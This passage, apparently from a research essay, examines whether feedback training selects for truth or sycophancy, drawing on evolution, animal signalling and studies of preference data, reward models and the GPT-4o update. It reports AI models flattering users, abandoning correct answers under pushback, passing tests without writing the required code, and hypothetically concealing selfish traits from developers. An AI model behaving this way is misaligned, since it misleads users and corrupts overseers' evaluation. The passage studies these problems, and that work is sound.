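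People who disagree about comparing AI training to natural selection may also disagree about the brain. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. He says that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives such learning a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. The more genes specify what people want, the better human wants are as evidence of what selection produces.

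Pope's objection seriously weakens the inference from human wants to a model's wants. It is a weaker argument that a model will be truthful, because learning within a lifetime can also go wrong. A child whose teacher praises answers that match the teacher's opinions may learn to report those opinions, even though there is no second level between the teacher's approval and the child's learning.

### Selective breeding as the better comparison

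Other critics would compare training to selective breeding rather than natural selection. A developer decides which answers earn reward, much as a farmer decides which cows reproduce. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia says that breeding basically works, since people have produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. She also says that evolution's results look less surprising by the same standard. Nobody faults a cow bred for milk for not trying to spread its genes. Likewise, if we describe our ancestors as selected for finding food, mates and allies, what people want looks much closer to what selection favoured.

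Doomimir replies with two cases where selective breeding backfired. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. When they selected for small subpopulations of insects, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. Simplicia accepts both cases, but thinks a breeder who thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted the results.

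The hens illustrate how selecting for truth can go wrong. The breeder wanted a productive coop but selected the hens that laid the most individually, and hens could raise their own output by bullying others. Similarly, a company may want accurate answers but select the ones users rate highly, even though agreeing with users can raise the ratings. Selection follows Price's equation in both cases, because the covariance depends on what the breeder or company measures. Breeding therefore gives developers more reason for hope than wild evolution does, but only if they can measure what they want.

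Breeding also has limits that training doesn't share. Simplicia notes that breeding works only with traits already present in a species, because new adaptations take too long to build. She can't imagine breeding an animal that speaks perfect English. Pretraining builds new abilities, starting from an untrained network. The later reinforcement stage is more like breeding, because it mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has.

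### When selection produces selfish traits

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions and so favour selfish systems that seek power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that the conditions can hold but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also satisfies the conditions, and many breeds are meek and obedient because aggressive animals were less likely to have puppies. People have bred other dogs to fight, so the traits that spread depend on what the breeder wants.

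Boudry and Friederich distinguish blind selection from domestication, in which people control reproduction. They argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. They expect AI systems to develop selfish traits if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision, the copies vary, and they compete for resources such as computing time. They also warn that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, because an army could deliberately select the most lethal ones.

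One objection is that an intelligent system might realise what its breeders are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because the system would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations of AI systems without developers noticing and selecting against it.

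This reply counters Hendrycks's argument about selfishness but does little to answer the concern about truth. A model can tell graders what they want to hear without any drive to preserve itself. It may be pursuing a high score, or it may only have a habit of agreeing. Boudry and Friederich's own example of cocker spaniels is a useful comparison. People like floppy ears and breed the dogs that have them, which is a simpler explanation than saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. Sycophancy can spread in the same way even when humans have complete control.

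The comparison to breeding is less simple in a market, where many people with different aims do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich observe that customers select products through their choices, which can produce results no company intended. For example, if customers prefer a flattering assistant, companies that value accuracy could lose users to companies whose assistants flatter them.

### Which conclusions need the analogy

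A falsehood spreads if it scores better than the truth, and this conclusion doesn't depend on biology. The covariance formula follows from the RLHF objective, and a short calculation shows that rare behaviour grows slowly under an ordinary gradient. Both results would hold even if natural selection worked differently. Friendliness can also increase agreement with mistakes for purely statistical reasons. These results have their own assumptions, but evidence about animals can't confirm or refute them.

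Claims about what a trained model will want need other support, because Price's equation gives the same result whatever produces the behaviour. Evolution could serve as an example of a process that selects for one thing and produces a creature that wants another. One example is enough to show that this can happen, if human wants count as one, which Pope disputes. But Turner's argument about the rubbish robot already shows this without using evolution. To argue from evolution that it will usually happen, or to predict what a model would want instead, gradient training must resemble evolution in the ways that shaped human wants. The known differences make that resemblance doubtful.

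Predictions that models will be selfish require training to resemble natural selection even more closely, because they assume that systems compete to reproduce without anybody choosing between them. The hopeful argument that models will come to care about honesty because people did depends on the analogy just as much, and the size of the genome is a good reason to doubt it. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader are much better evidence of whether it pursues its score than either argument.

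## Whether natural selection favours true beliefs and honest signals

If selection spreads whatever scores best, it should also spread false beliefs in animals when those beliefs help them survive and reproduce. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how often that happens. They also study the separate question of whether animals signal honestly to one another. A false belief usually harms the animal that holds it, but a false signal may benefit the sender and harm the receiver that believes it.

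### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection has shaped our perception to hide reality, whereas vision scientists commonly assume that more accurate perception makes an animal fitter. Hoffman and his colleagues compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons let people control the machine without knowing anything about its circuits. Much of the mathematical support comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, which compares two ways of choosing between things that an animal can't observe directly.

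Each state of the world $w$ has a payoff in fitness, $f(w)$, and produces a sensation $x$. Both strategies know the payoffs and the correct probability of each state given the sensation, $P(w \mid x)$. The *Truth* strategy assumes that the most probable state is the real one, and chooses the sensation whose assumed state has the highest payoff. The *Fitness-only* strategy averages over all the states that could have produced the sensation,

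$$F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w \mid x)$$

and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

In their example, an animal chooses between foods by two sensations, here labelled A and B:

| Food | Payoff | Share of all food | Chance of producing A | Chance of producing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Sensation A most probably comes from food 2, and B from food 3. The Truth strategy counts only the payoffs of these most probable foods, 4 for A and 3 for B, so it chooses A. But B comes from the excellent food 1 in 20% of cases, compared with about 8% for A. The average payoff is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so the Fitness-only strategy chooses B and does better.

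Fitness-only picks the sensation with the highest average payoff by definition, so its choice can never have a lower average payoff than Truth's. In their theorem, Prakash and colleagues calculate that with $n$ possible sensations, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth in at least $(n-3)/(n-1)$ of all combinations of payoffs and prior probabilities. This lower bound is a third for 4 sensations and 98% for 100.

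This estimate assumes that every pairing of the two strategies' top-ranked sensations is equally likely, which is reasonable if payoffs vary arbitrarily from one state to the next. But if similar states have similar payoffs, and each sensation comes from a narrow range of states, the payoff in the most probable state tends to be close to the average payoff, and the two strategies will often agree.

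The theorem also shows less about truth than its name suggests. The winning strategy needs accurate probabilities for the states of the world, including the 20% chance that B means excellent food. The losing strategy starts with the same information but discards most of it. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that an animal would benefit from getting the probabilities wrong. Prakash and colleagues treat the shared set-up as a way to compare the strategies, and doubt that perception works by inferring states of an objective world at all.

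### When payoffs follow the structure of the world

The later paper *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption about payoffs more explicitly. Its example is a creature that sees only light grey and dark grey and uses them to find a resource. One version sees light grey when there is a lot of the resource. The other sees light grey when there is a medium amount and dark grey when there is either a little or a lot. If more is always better, the first version does well, while the second cannot tell a lot from a little. If a medium amount is best, the second does better, even though its perceptions don't preserve the order of amounts in the world.

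Accurate perception is fitter, then, if the payoffs preserve the relevant structure of the world. Prakash and colleagues argue that they rarely do. Too little oxygen kills us and so does too much, and the same goes for blood sugar. They also count the possibilities. With $n$ amounts of a resource and $m$ levels of payoff, the share of payoff functions that preserve the order of amounts is

$$\frac{2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}}{m^n-(m-1)^n}$$

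where the bottom line counts every function that reaches the highest payoff at least once. For ten amounts and ten payoff levels, this is about 1 in 67,000, and it approaches zero as the numbers grow.

The count gives the same weight to a payoff function that rises and falls smoothly as to one in which five sips of water are healthy, six are deadly and seven are healthy again. Prakash and colleagues answer that equal weighting is the only unbiased choice, and that anyone who prefers another must explain why natural selection would favour it. Physics and chemistry seem to provide that explanation, because a small change in the amount of water or salt usually has a small effect on a body. The test is also so strict that a payoff function fails if it rises over nine amounts and dips slightly at the tenth, even though a creature that followed it would rank most amounts correctly.

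In the oxygen case, however, a smooth payoff still doesn't favour accurate perception. The payoff has a single peak in the middle, so a creature that sees only two shades of grey and needs only oxygen would do best by seeing both extremes as the same shade. The most persuasive replies therefore keep the peaked payoffs and change something else.

### Perception that serves many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. To choose where to lay its eggs, the frog only needs to see whether a pool is good or bad. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a frog that sees fresh and very salty pools as the same can't tell which pools have them, while one that sees how salty each pool is can both find the larvae and choose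 where to lay its eggs.

They tested this with simulated evolution. Each creature saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, and its perception counted as accurate if all the red amounts lay on one side of all the green ones. In each generation, 1,000 creatures made 100 choices, and those that earned more had more offspring. A creature always knew which goal it was pursuing and which colour was better for it, but it couldn't change what it saw. After 1,500 generations, accurate perception was the most common strategy in 8% of simulations with one payoff function and 12% with five. It was the most common in most simulations with 200 payoff functions, and in 97% with 2,000.

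Hoffman had earlier said there was no principled reason why several payoff functions would produce accurate perception, though he left the question open. Berke and colleagues argue against the idea that selection would favour perceiving a thing's average payoff across all goals, because a creature needs to know what the thing is worth when it acts. An apple's average value as food and as a missile is little use to a creature deciding whether to eat it or throw it.

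The result depends on perception staying fixed while goals change. If a pool could look different to a frog when it was hungry and when it was about to lay eggs, each perception could distort the world to suit that goal. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions, which persist after people learn the truth, as a sign that goals and knowledge have little influence on what we see, but they acknowledge that this is controversial. The result also depends on smooth payoff functions. If payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, there would be no benefit in seeing neighbouring amounts as alike, and more goals would not favour accuracy. Also, 200 goals is a lot, although the creatures had only two colours to work with.

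Even an animal with few goals can benefit from accurate perception if it has to combine information from several senses. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez models a bark beetle that chooses trees by their smell and the colour of their bark. A weak smell is best on dark trees, and a strong smell is best on light ones. The part of the beetle that detects smell has no information about colour, so it can't identify the good trees. A system whose signals keep smells in order of strength, and which leaves the choice to a part that also receives the colour, scores 0.66 on average. The best system that groups smells by their usefulness scores 0.44. The accurate system does better once the best smells for the two colours are more than about 0.15 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

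Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, argue that a changing environment also generally favours organisms that use their information to track reality, and that information which seems useless now can increase fitness, at least up to a point. All these replies assume that selection acts only on fitness. They show that when an animal can't know in advance how it will use information, accurate information is often the most useful.

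### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extends the doubt from perception to belief in general. He argues against naturalism, the view that nothing supernatural exists. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, sets out the argument as follows. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or we cannot tell what it is. Anyone who accepts both therefore has a reason to stop trusting their own mind. Nothing can remove that reason, because any attempt would rely on the same mind, so they also have a reason to give up all their other beliefs, including naturalism.

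Plantinga's argument depends on its first step. Selection rewards behaviour, and he holds that many false beliefs could produce the same behaviour as true ones. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs from a tiger because he wants to pet it and thinks running away is the best way to do so. Or the content of beliefs may not affect behaviour at all, in which case selection couldn't act on it.

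Law replies in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* (2012) that selection would favour true beliefs even then, provided there is a conceptual link between what a belief is about and how it makes its owner behave. For example, suppose a thirsty animal's only water lies to the north. A brain state counts as the belief that there is water to the north partly because, together with thirst, it tends to make the animal go north. Selection favours animals that go north, so it favours brain states that count as that true belief, whether or not the belief's content itself causes the behaviour.

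This reply is strong for beliefs closely connected with action. Paul's behaviour also becomes harder to explain when he has other goals. If he thinks running away is how you pet things, he will never pet a dog, and he will need a different false belief for each animal he meets. But few actions depend on whether naturalism is true, so Law's link gives much less support to beliefs of that kind. Confidence in them has to come from the methods people use to check abstract claims, which evolution did not supply ready-made.

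Other critics object to the probabilistic reasoning. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, find serious errors in both the main argument, described above, and a preliminary one meant to show directly that naturalism and evolution are improbable given that our minds are reliable. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, concedes an error in the preliminary argument but holds that the main one still works.

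### Cautious action and false belief

The usual evidence that selection favours some false beliefs comes from situations in which one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. Psychologists call the study of these cases error management. Suppose a rustle in the grass means a predator 5% of the time. Fleeing from nothing costs 1, ignoring a predator costs 100, and fleeing in time costs nothing. An animal that always flees pays 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on average, while one that always stays pays 0.05 × 100 = 5. Fleeing is better whenever the probability $p$ of a predator satisfies

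$$100\,p > 1-p$$

which means whenever it is above about 1%.

Selection favours always fleeing here, but it need not favour a false belief. An animal might flee because it believes a predator is present, which is false 19 times out of 20, or because it correctly believes there is a 5% chance of one. An animal that believed whatever was most probable, and acted on that, would stay and lose 5, for the same reason that the Truth strategy chose the worse food.

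The false belief becomes a disadvantage when the animal uses it for other decisions. Suppose the animal must also decide whether to abandon its burrow. If it leaves, it loses 10 if there is no predator and nothing if there is one. On average, it loses 5 by staying and 9.5 by leaving. An animal with the correct probability therefore flees from the rustle but keeps its burrow, while one that is certain of a predator also gives up the burrow.

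In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), a reader recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as if it were 20 feet away, and so survives more often. An animal with accurate sight could get the same benefit by fleeing from predators at 30 feet, but evolution may not be able to adjust the rule for fleeing as easily as it can adjust the eye. If it can't, selection may favour the distorted perception. The reader adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic errors in human vision help us tell things apart.

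In *The evolution of misbelief*, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett ask whether any false beliefs are adaptive in a stronger sense, where the false belief itself does some good. They exclude errors caused by a breakdown in how people form beliefs, cautious policies that involve no commitment to a belief, and errors that are only by-products of a usefully biased system. Of the candidates they survey, they conclude that only positive illusions qualify. These are overly favourable views that people hold of themselves and their prospects.

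Critics dispute even this modest conclusion from both sides. Millikan (2010) doubts that positive illusions meet the criteria. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs, but that positive illusions are a weak example. Part of the difficulty is that confidence may help by making people try harder or by impressing others, as in Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. In that second case, selection favours the belief because of the signal it produces.

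### What keeps animal signals honest

Biologists call a signal honest if it reliably matches what it indicates, whatever the sender believes, so an honest signal is like a true answer rather than an honest model. Martínez's two systems belong to the same beetle and gain or lose together. His model also puts no penalty on sending signals, so the only problem is how to pass on the most useful information. When the sender and receiver are different animals, the sender may do better if the receiver believes something false.

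Signals can stay honest if an animal loses more than it gains by sending a false one. Suppose a male gains 10 units of fitness when rivals take him for a strong fighter, and a display of strength takes 4 units from a strong male and 12 from a weak one. Strong males display, for a net gain of 6, while a weak male who displayed would have a net loss of 2. If the display took only 8 units from a weak male, he would display too, and rivals could not use it to tell who was strong. Honest animals need not lose anything by signalling. The display would be just as reliable if it took nothing from strong males and still took 12 units from weak ones.

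Checking can supply the cost. If rivals challenge a displaying male with probability $q$, and a weak male who is challenged loses $k$ instead of gaining $b$, bluffing pays when

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,k$$

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, bluffing is a bad strategy if rivals challenge more than one display in five. But the challenger also loses something by challenging, so rivals have a reason to check less often once most displays are honest.

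Repeated dealings have a similar effect if receivers remember who misled them. Suppose a false signal gains the sender 10 once, then loses it 3 at each later meeting because the other animal no longer believes it. If there is always a 90% chance of another meeting, the sender can expect nine more and a total loss of 27, which outweighs the gain. If the chance is 50%, it can expect one more and a loss of 3, so the lie is worth telling. Vervet monkeys that hear repeated false calls from one individual come to ignore its calls while still responding to those of others.

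Deception persists when receivers would lose more by ignoring the signal than by responding to it. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives real alarm calls when it sees a predator, but it also gives false ones and steals the food that other animals drop as they flee. With the losses in the earlier example, other animals should still flee if only 2% of the alarms are real, because the average loss is 2 from ignoring an alarm and 0.98 from fleeing. If the share of real alarms fell below about 1%, they would do better to keep eating, and false alarms would stop working. Selection can thus leave a stable mixture of true and false signals, in which receivers respond even though they know that many alarms are false.

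### Why a model's answers resemble signals

A frog that misjudges how salty a pool is will lose its eggs, whatever other animals think. A language model's answer earns its reward through its effect on a grader. If a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a rater likes the reply, the score is high, and the model never has to act on the false answer itself. This makes its answers more like alarm calls, which benefit the caller through their effect on other animals, than like the frog's perception of salt.

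The model's internal representations are more like beliefs, because the same ones serve many tasks. What a model represents about Canberra helps it continue an encyclopedia article, plan a trip and correct a mistaken user. Berke and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect such representations to stay accurate even when training rewards false answers. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic model fits this, since it still represented the right answers after it stopped giving them. The analogy with belief is weaker for facts that a model uses only when one kind of grader asks about them.

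Tests that run a program are closer to the frog's pool, because code that crashes fails however persuasive its comments are. But the resemblance extends only to what the tests check, which is why some models could pass without writing the kernels they were asked for.

When people judge a model's answers, selection favours truth if a false answer earns no more reward on average than a true one. A false sentence takes a model about as much computation to write as a true one, so the grading has to penalise falsehood. By the inequality for bluffing, a developer who checks one answer in five has to make the penalty for a detected falsehood more than four times the reward for an undetected one. This works only if the checks can detect the falsehood and the model can't predict which answers the developer will check. If it could predict them, it could learn to be truthful only in those answers.

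Repeated dealings give less protection, because a model's reward usually arrives before anybody acts on the answer. A user who follows a model's reply and books a flight to Sydney for a meeting in Canberra will discover the mistake, but may already have given the reply a thumbs-up. Developers could delay the rating until users have seen the outcome, which would give users more reason to reward true answers. That is easier for a travel plan than for medical advice whose effects take years to appear.

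Graders also lack a defence that receivers have in nature. Animals that keep falling for false signals have fewer offspring, so selection makes later generations better at resisting them. A rater who prefers a false answer usually loses nothing, and a reward model keeps making the same mistake throughout training unless developers notice and correct it.

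## Evidence from human feedback: agreement, persuasion and accuracy

Raters usually lose nothing by preferring a false answer, but they may not do so often. Researchers disagree about how often human feedback favours false answers and how much of this preference a model picks up in training. Some have studied people's choices between answers, others the reward models that developers fit to those choices, and others the finished models.

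### What people choose

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants whose developers had all used human feedback. They looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. They used a language model to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights the features to predict which answer the person chose.

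The regression, which used a simple list of features, correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on pairs outside its training data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters was about 72% accurate on the same kind of data. When truthfulness and the other features were equal, people were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

This shows that raters like agreement, but it doesn't show how often they prefer a false answer to a true one, because an answer that endorses a mistake also loses the credit raters give for truth. As an example with invented numbers, if agreement adds 0.3 to the log-odds that raters choose an answer and truthfulness adds 0.5, they would choose a false answer that endorses the mistake over a correction only 45% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices would still score the correction higher, even though the raters favor agreement.

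Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement with users' claims. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 99 new examples, the model's verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the experts' in 92.9% of cases.

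The datasets used different kinds of raters. For hh-rlhf, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two answers to their own questions. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries to study differences in values.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
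|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but optimisation can amplify its effect. If every agreeing answer had a 59% chance of beating every correction, the reward gap would be about 0.35, and ideal training at $\beta = 3$ would raise agreement from 20% to 42%.

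That calculation would overstate the danger if people mostly preferred agreement with true claims. In hh-rlhf they largely did. The difference was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But in Chatbot Arena the figures were 14.2 and 23.4, so voters favoured agreement most where the user was wrong. In Community Alignment they were 4.1 and −2.3, so people slightly preferred answers that challenged the invalid claims. The main breakdown has no figure for invalid factual claims, which would be the closest match to a user who thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney.

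The contrast between Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf fits the conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions, but only weakly supports it, because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers. Higher stakes raised the preference for agreement from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. There may therefore be no single rate at which human raters prefer a false answer, since the rate depends on who is rating and what they are asked to do.

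Even when raters judge comparisons well, a model could learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. This may happen if most users' claims in a dataset are valid, because raters will then have good reason to reward agreement. Similarly, rewarding Bottman and Oblomkov's models for correctly approving good code also led them to approve buggy code.

### What reward models score higher

Shapira and colleagues measured the next step, how people's choices carry over into a reward model's scores. In some of their prompts, as in the Sydney example, an unsure user suggested an answer to a factual question. In others, the model had already answered and the user replied that the answer didn't seem right.

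For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to endorse the user's view and 64 correcting the user with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average score. That share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user only suggested one.

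They then tested whether these scores predicted the effect of best-of-$N$ selection on a different model's answers. Increasing $N$ made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and less sycophantic on the rest, as expected from the covariance theorem.

On most of these prompts the reward model preferred the correction, so stronger optimisation made the answers more truthful. This counts against the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to agree. But a developer who optimises harder against the same reward model to gain accuracy on most questions will lose accuracy on a large minority, so it is risky to rely on graders that are right most of the time.

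Optimisation can raise or lower the average rate at which a model agrees with mistakes. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with mistakes 20% of the time on every prompt. If optimisation raises this rate to 50% on the 35% of prompts where the grader is wrong and lowers it to 10% on the rest, the average rises to 24%, even though the model improved on nearly two thirds of the prompts. This can happen because the rate can fall by at most 20 percentage points where the grader is right, but can rise by up to 80 where the grader is wrong.

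The 30–40% figure is a rough guide at best. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues note that the reward models may have given high scores for this style rather than for the agreement. A few prompts are also odd, such as one in which the user suggests that the assistant's favourite colour is blue, so there is no false belief to correct. The reward models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, while companies often use much larger ones. The result about direction is more secure, because the scores predicted the effect of selection on answers from a separate model.

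### Whether training makes models more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues compared a public model trained by RLHF with the same model before that training. The trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. However, they compared only one pair of models, and they hadn't trained the RLHF version on the reward scores they measured, so the comparison can't show that those scores caused the increase.

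Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made the comparison at every stage of training for three open models. They used three tests:

- In the pushback test, the model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and a second model then disputes its answers with increasingly forceful arguments. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
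- In the opinion test, a user describes his background and views, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's views would side with him about half the time.
- In the social test, people ask for advice or describe a conflict. The score averages several measures, such as how often the model validates the user or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final version |
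|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
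| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change was a rise of about 0.3 points. By contrast, all six scores on the opinion and social tests rose by between 8 and 35 points from the base model to the end of training on demonstrations. Not all of this rise came from the demonstrations, because SmolLM3 first went through mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller and higher-quality set of texts, and most of its rise on the opinion test came then. On the pushback test, all three models scored lower after demonstrations than their base models did, but base models are hard to score because they often produce malformed answers. SmolLM3's score on this test had dropped to 24.5% after mid-training, and the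 demonstrations raised it to 53.4%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. The table supports this for the three models tested, all of which are small, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Developers generated many of the demonstrations with more capable models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had become sycophantic, training on their demonstrations could have made the new models sycophantic too. The increase would then appear during training on demonstrations, even though it originated in the earlier models' preference training.

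They also looked for the source in the training data. For each model, they found a direction in its internal activity that separates answers agreeing with a user from answers that don't, and checked that strengthening activity along it made the model more sycophantic. In the preference data, the chosen answers activated this direction more than the rejected ones for all three models, so the comparisons leaned towards agreement. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples, and the four datasets that activated the direction most all consisted of demonstrations. This evidence is only suggestive, because activating the direction during training does not necessarily make the model more sycophantic afterwards.

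In their last stage of training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained on automatically graded answers. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points during that stage, more than in either earlier stage. It is not obvious why a grader that checks solutions would reward agreement about politics or philosophy. A formula that treats each prompt separately would not have predicted the increase from the answer key, whatever its cause. Replacing human raters with programs therefore does not guarantee less sycophancy.

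An experiment that changes only the grader gives better evidence about causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with rewards from a language model that followed a written rubric. They chose 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write two rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. Their request for the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still called for rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

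After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained on the emphasised values failed to object in 39.9% of cases where a claim needed challenging, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposite values. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The model therefore learned an unrequested bias from its grader.

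The effect was small, however, given that the rubrics sometimes called for agreement almost explicitly. The test also favoured finding an effect, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values that were likely to produce sycophancy. Values picked at random moved the model towards sycophancy in some cases and away from it in others. The result fits both the claim that training favours what scores well and the claim that existing habits change slowly, and it gives some idea of how fast they change, at least for one small model. The gap was still growing when training stopped.

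### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-known case in a product. Along with changes to memory and fresher training data, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

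For example, suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point higher than agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 1.5 points higher. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, corrections still lead by 0.25 points, and ideal training at $\beta = 3$ would reduce agreement from 20% to 11%. If the ratings count 0.8 times as much, agreement leads by 0.2 points and rises to 31%. A modest change in the weight on the ratings therefore reverses the result, and testing the ratings alone for usefulness would not reveal this.

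OpenAI then released the model despite its expert testers' doubts, partly because of user ratings. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none to look for sycophancy. Many users complained after the release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

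The episode shows that people can rate a flattering model well in a brief comparison but object to it in regular use. It is weaker evidence of how thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback affected the model's weights, because OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published an experiment that separates their effects. Memory might have contributed even if the ratings were sound, because a model with more information about a user can fit its agreement more closely to that user's views.

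### How sycophantic recent models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested that possibility as part of a wider comparison of 14 models, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages from imaginary users, each containing a claim that a good answer should challenge or qualify. When the models had no information about the user, they wrongly went along with the claim between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, depending on the model. Several Claude models had rates close to zero.

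They then put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. This raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 points. The smallest increase was 0.3 points, for Claude Opus 4.6, and the largest was 21.4, for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by about 1.5 points, so the increase came from information about the user and not simply from a longer prompt.

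The models also wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who showed little interest in hearing another view, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who welcomed one. An honest model might phrase its correction differently for the two kinds of user, but it shouldn't leave the correction out for those who want it less. The difference in rates doesn't show why the models agreed. A model could agree because it predicts that the user wants agreement, because it predicts a better grade, or because resistant users and compliant replies tend to occur together in its training data.

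These figures come from artificial messages designed to elicit sycophancy, graded by another model, so they don't measure how often users encounter it in ordinary conversations. Companies have released models that almost never fail this test and models that fail it nearly half the time, so modern training does not make a high failure rate inevitable. A low rate on claims that a grader can recognise as false is much weaker evidence about how a model handles questions on which its developers are themselves mistaken.

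There is less direct evidence about whether users want sycophantic answers. The votes in Chatbot Arena and the ratings of GPT-4o suggest that many do in the short run. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues' analysis of four preference datasets, in which the answers people preferred were slightly more socially sycophantic than the ones they rejected.

### Do models learn to persuade their graders?

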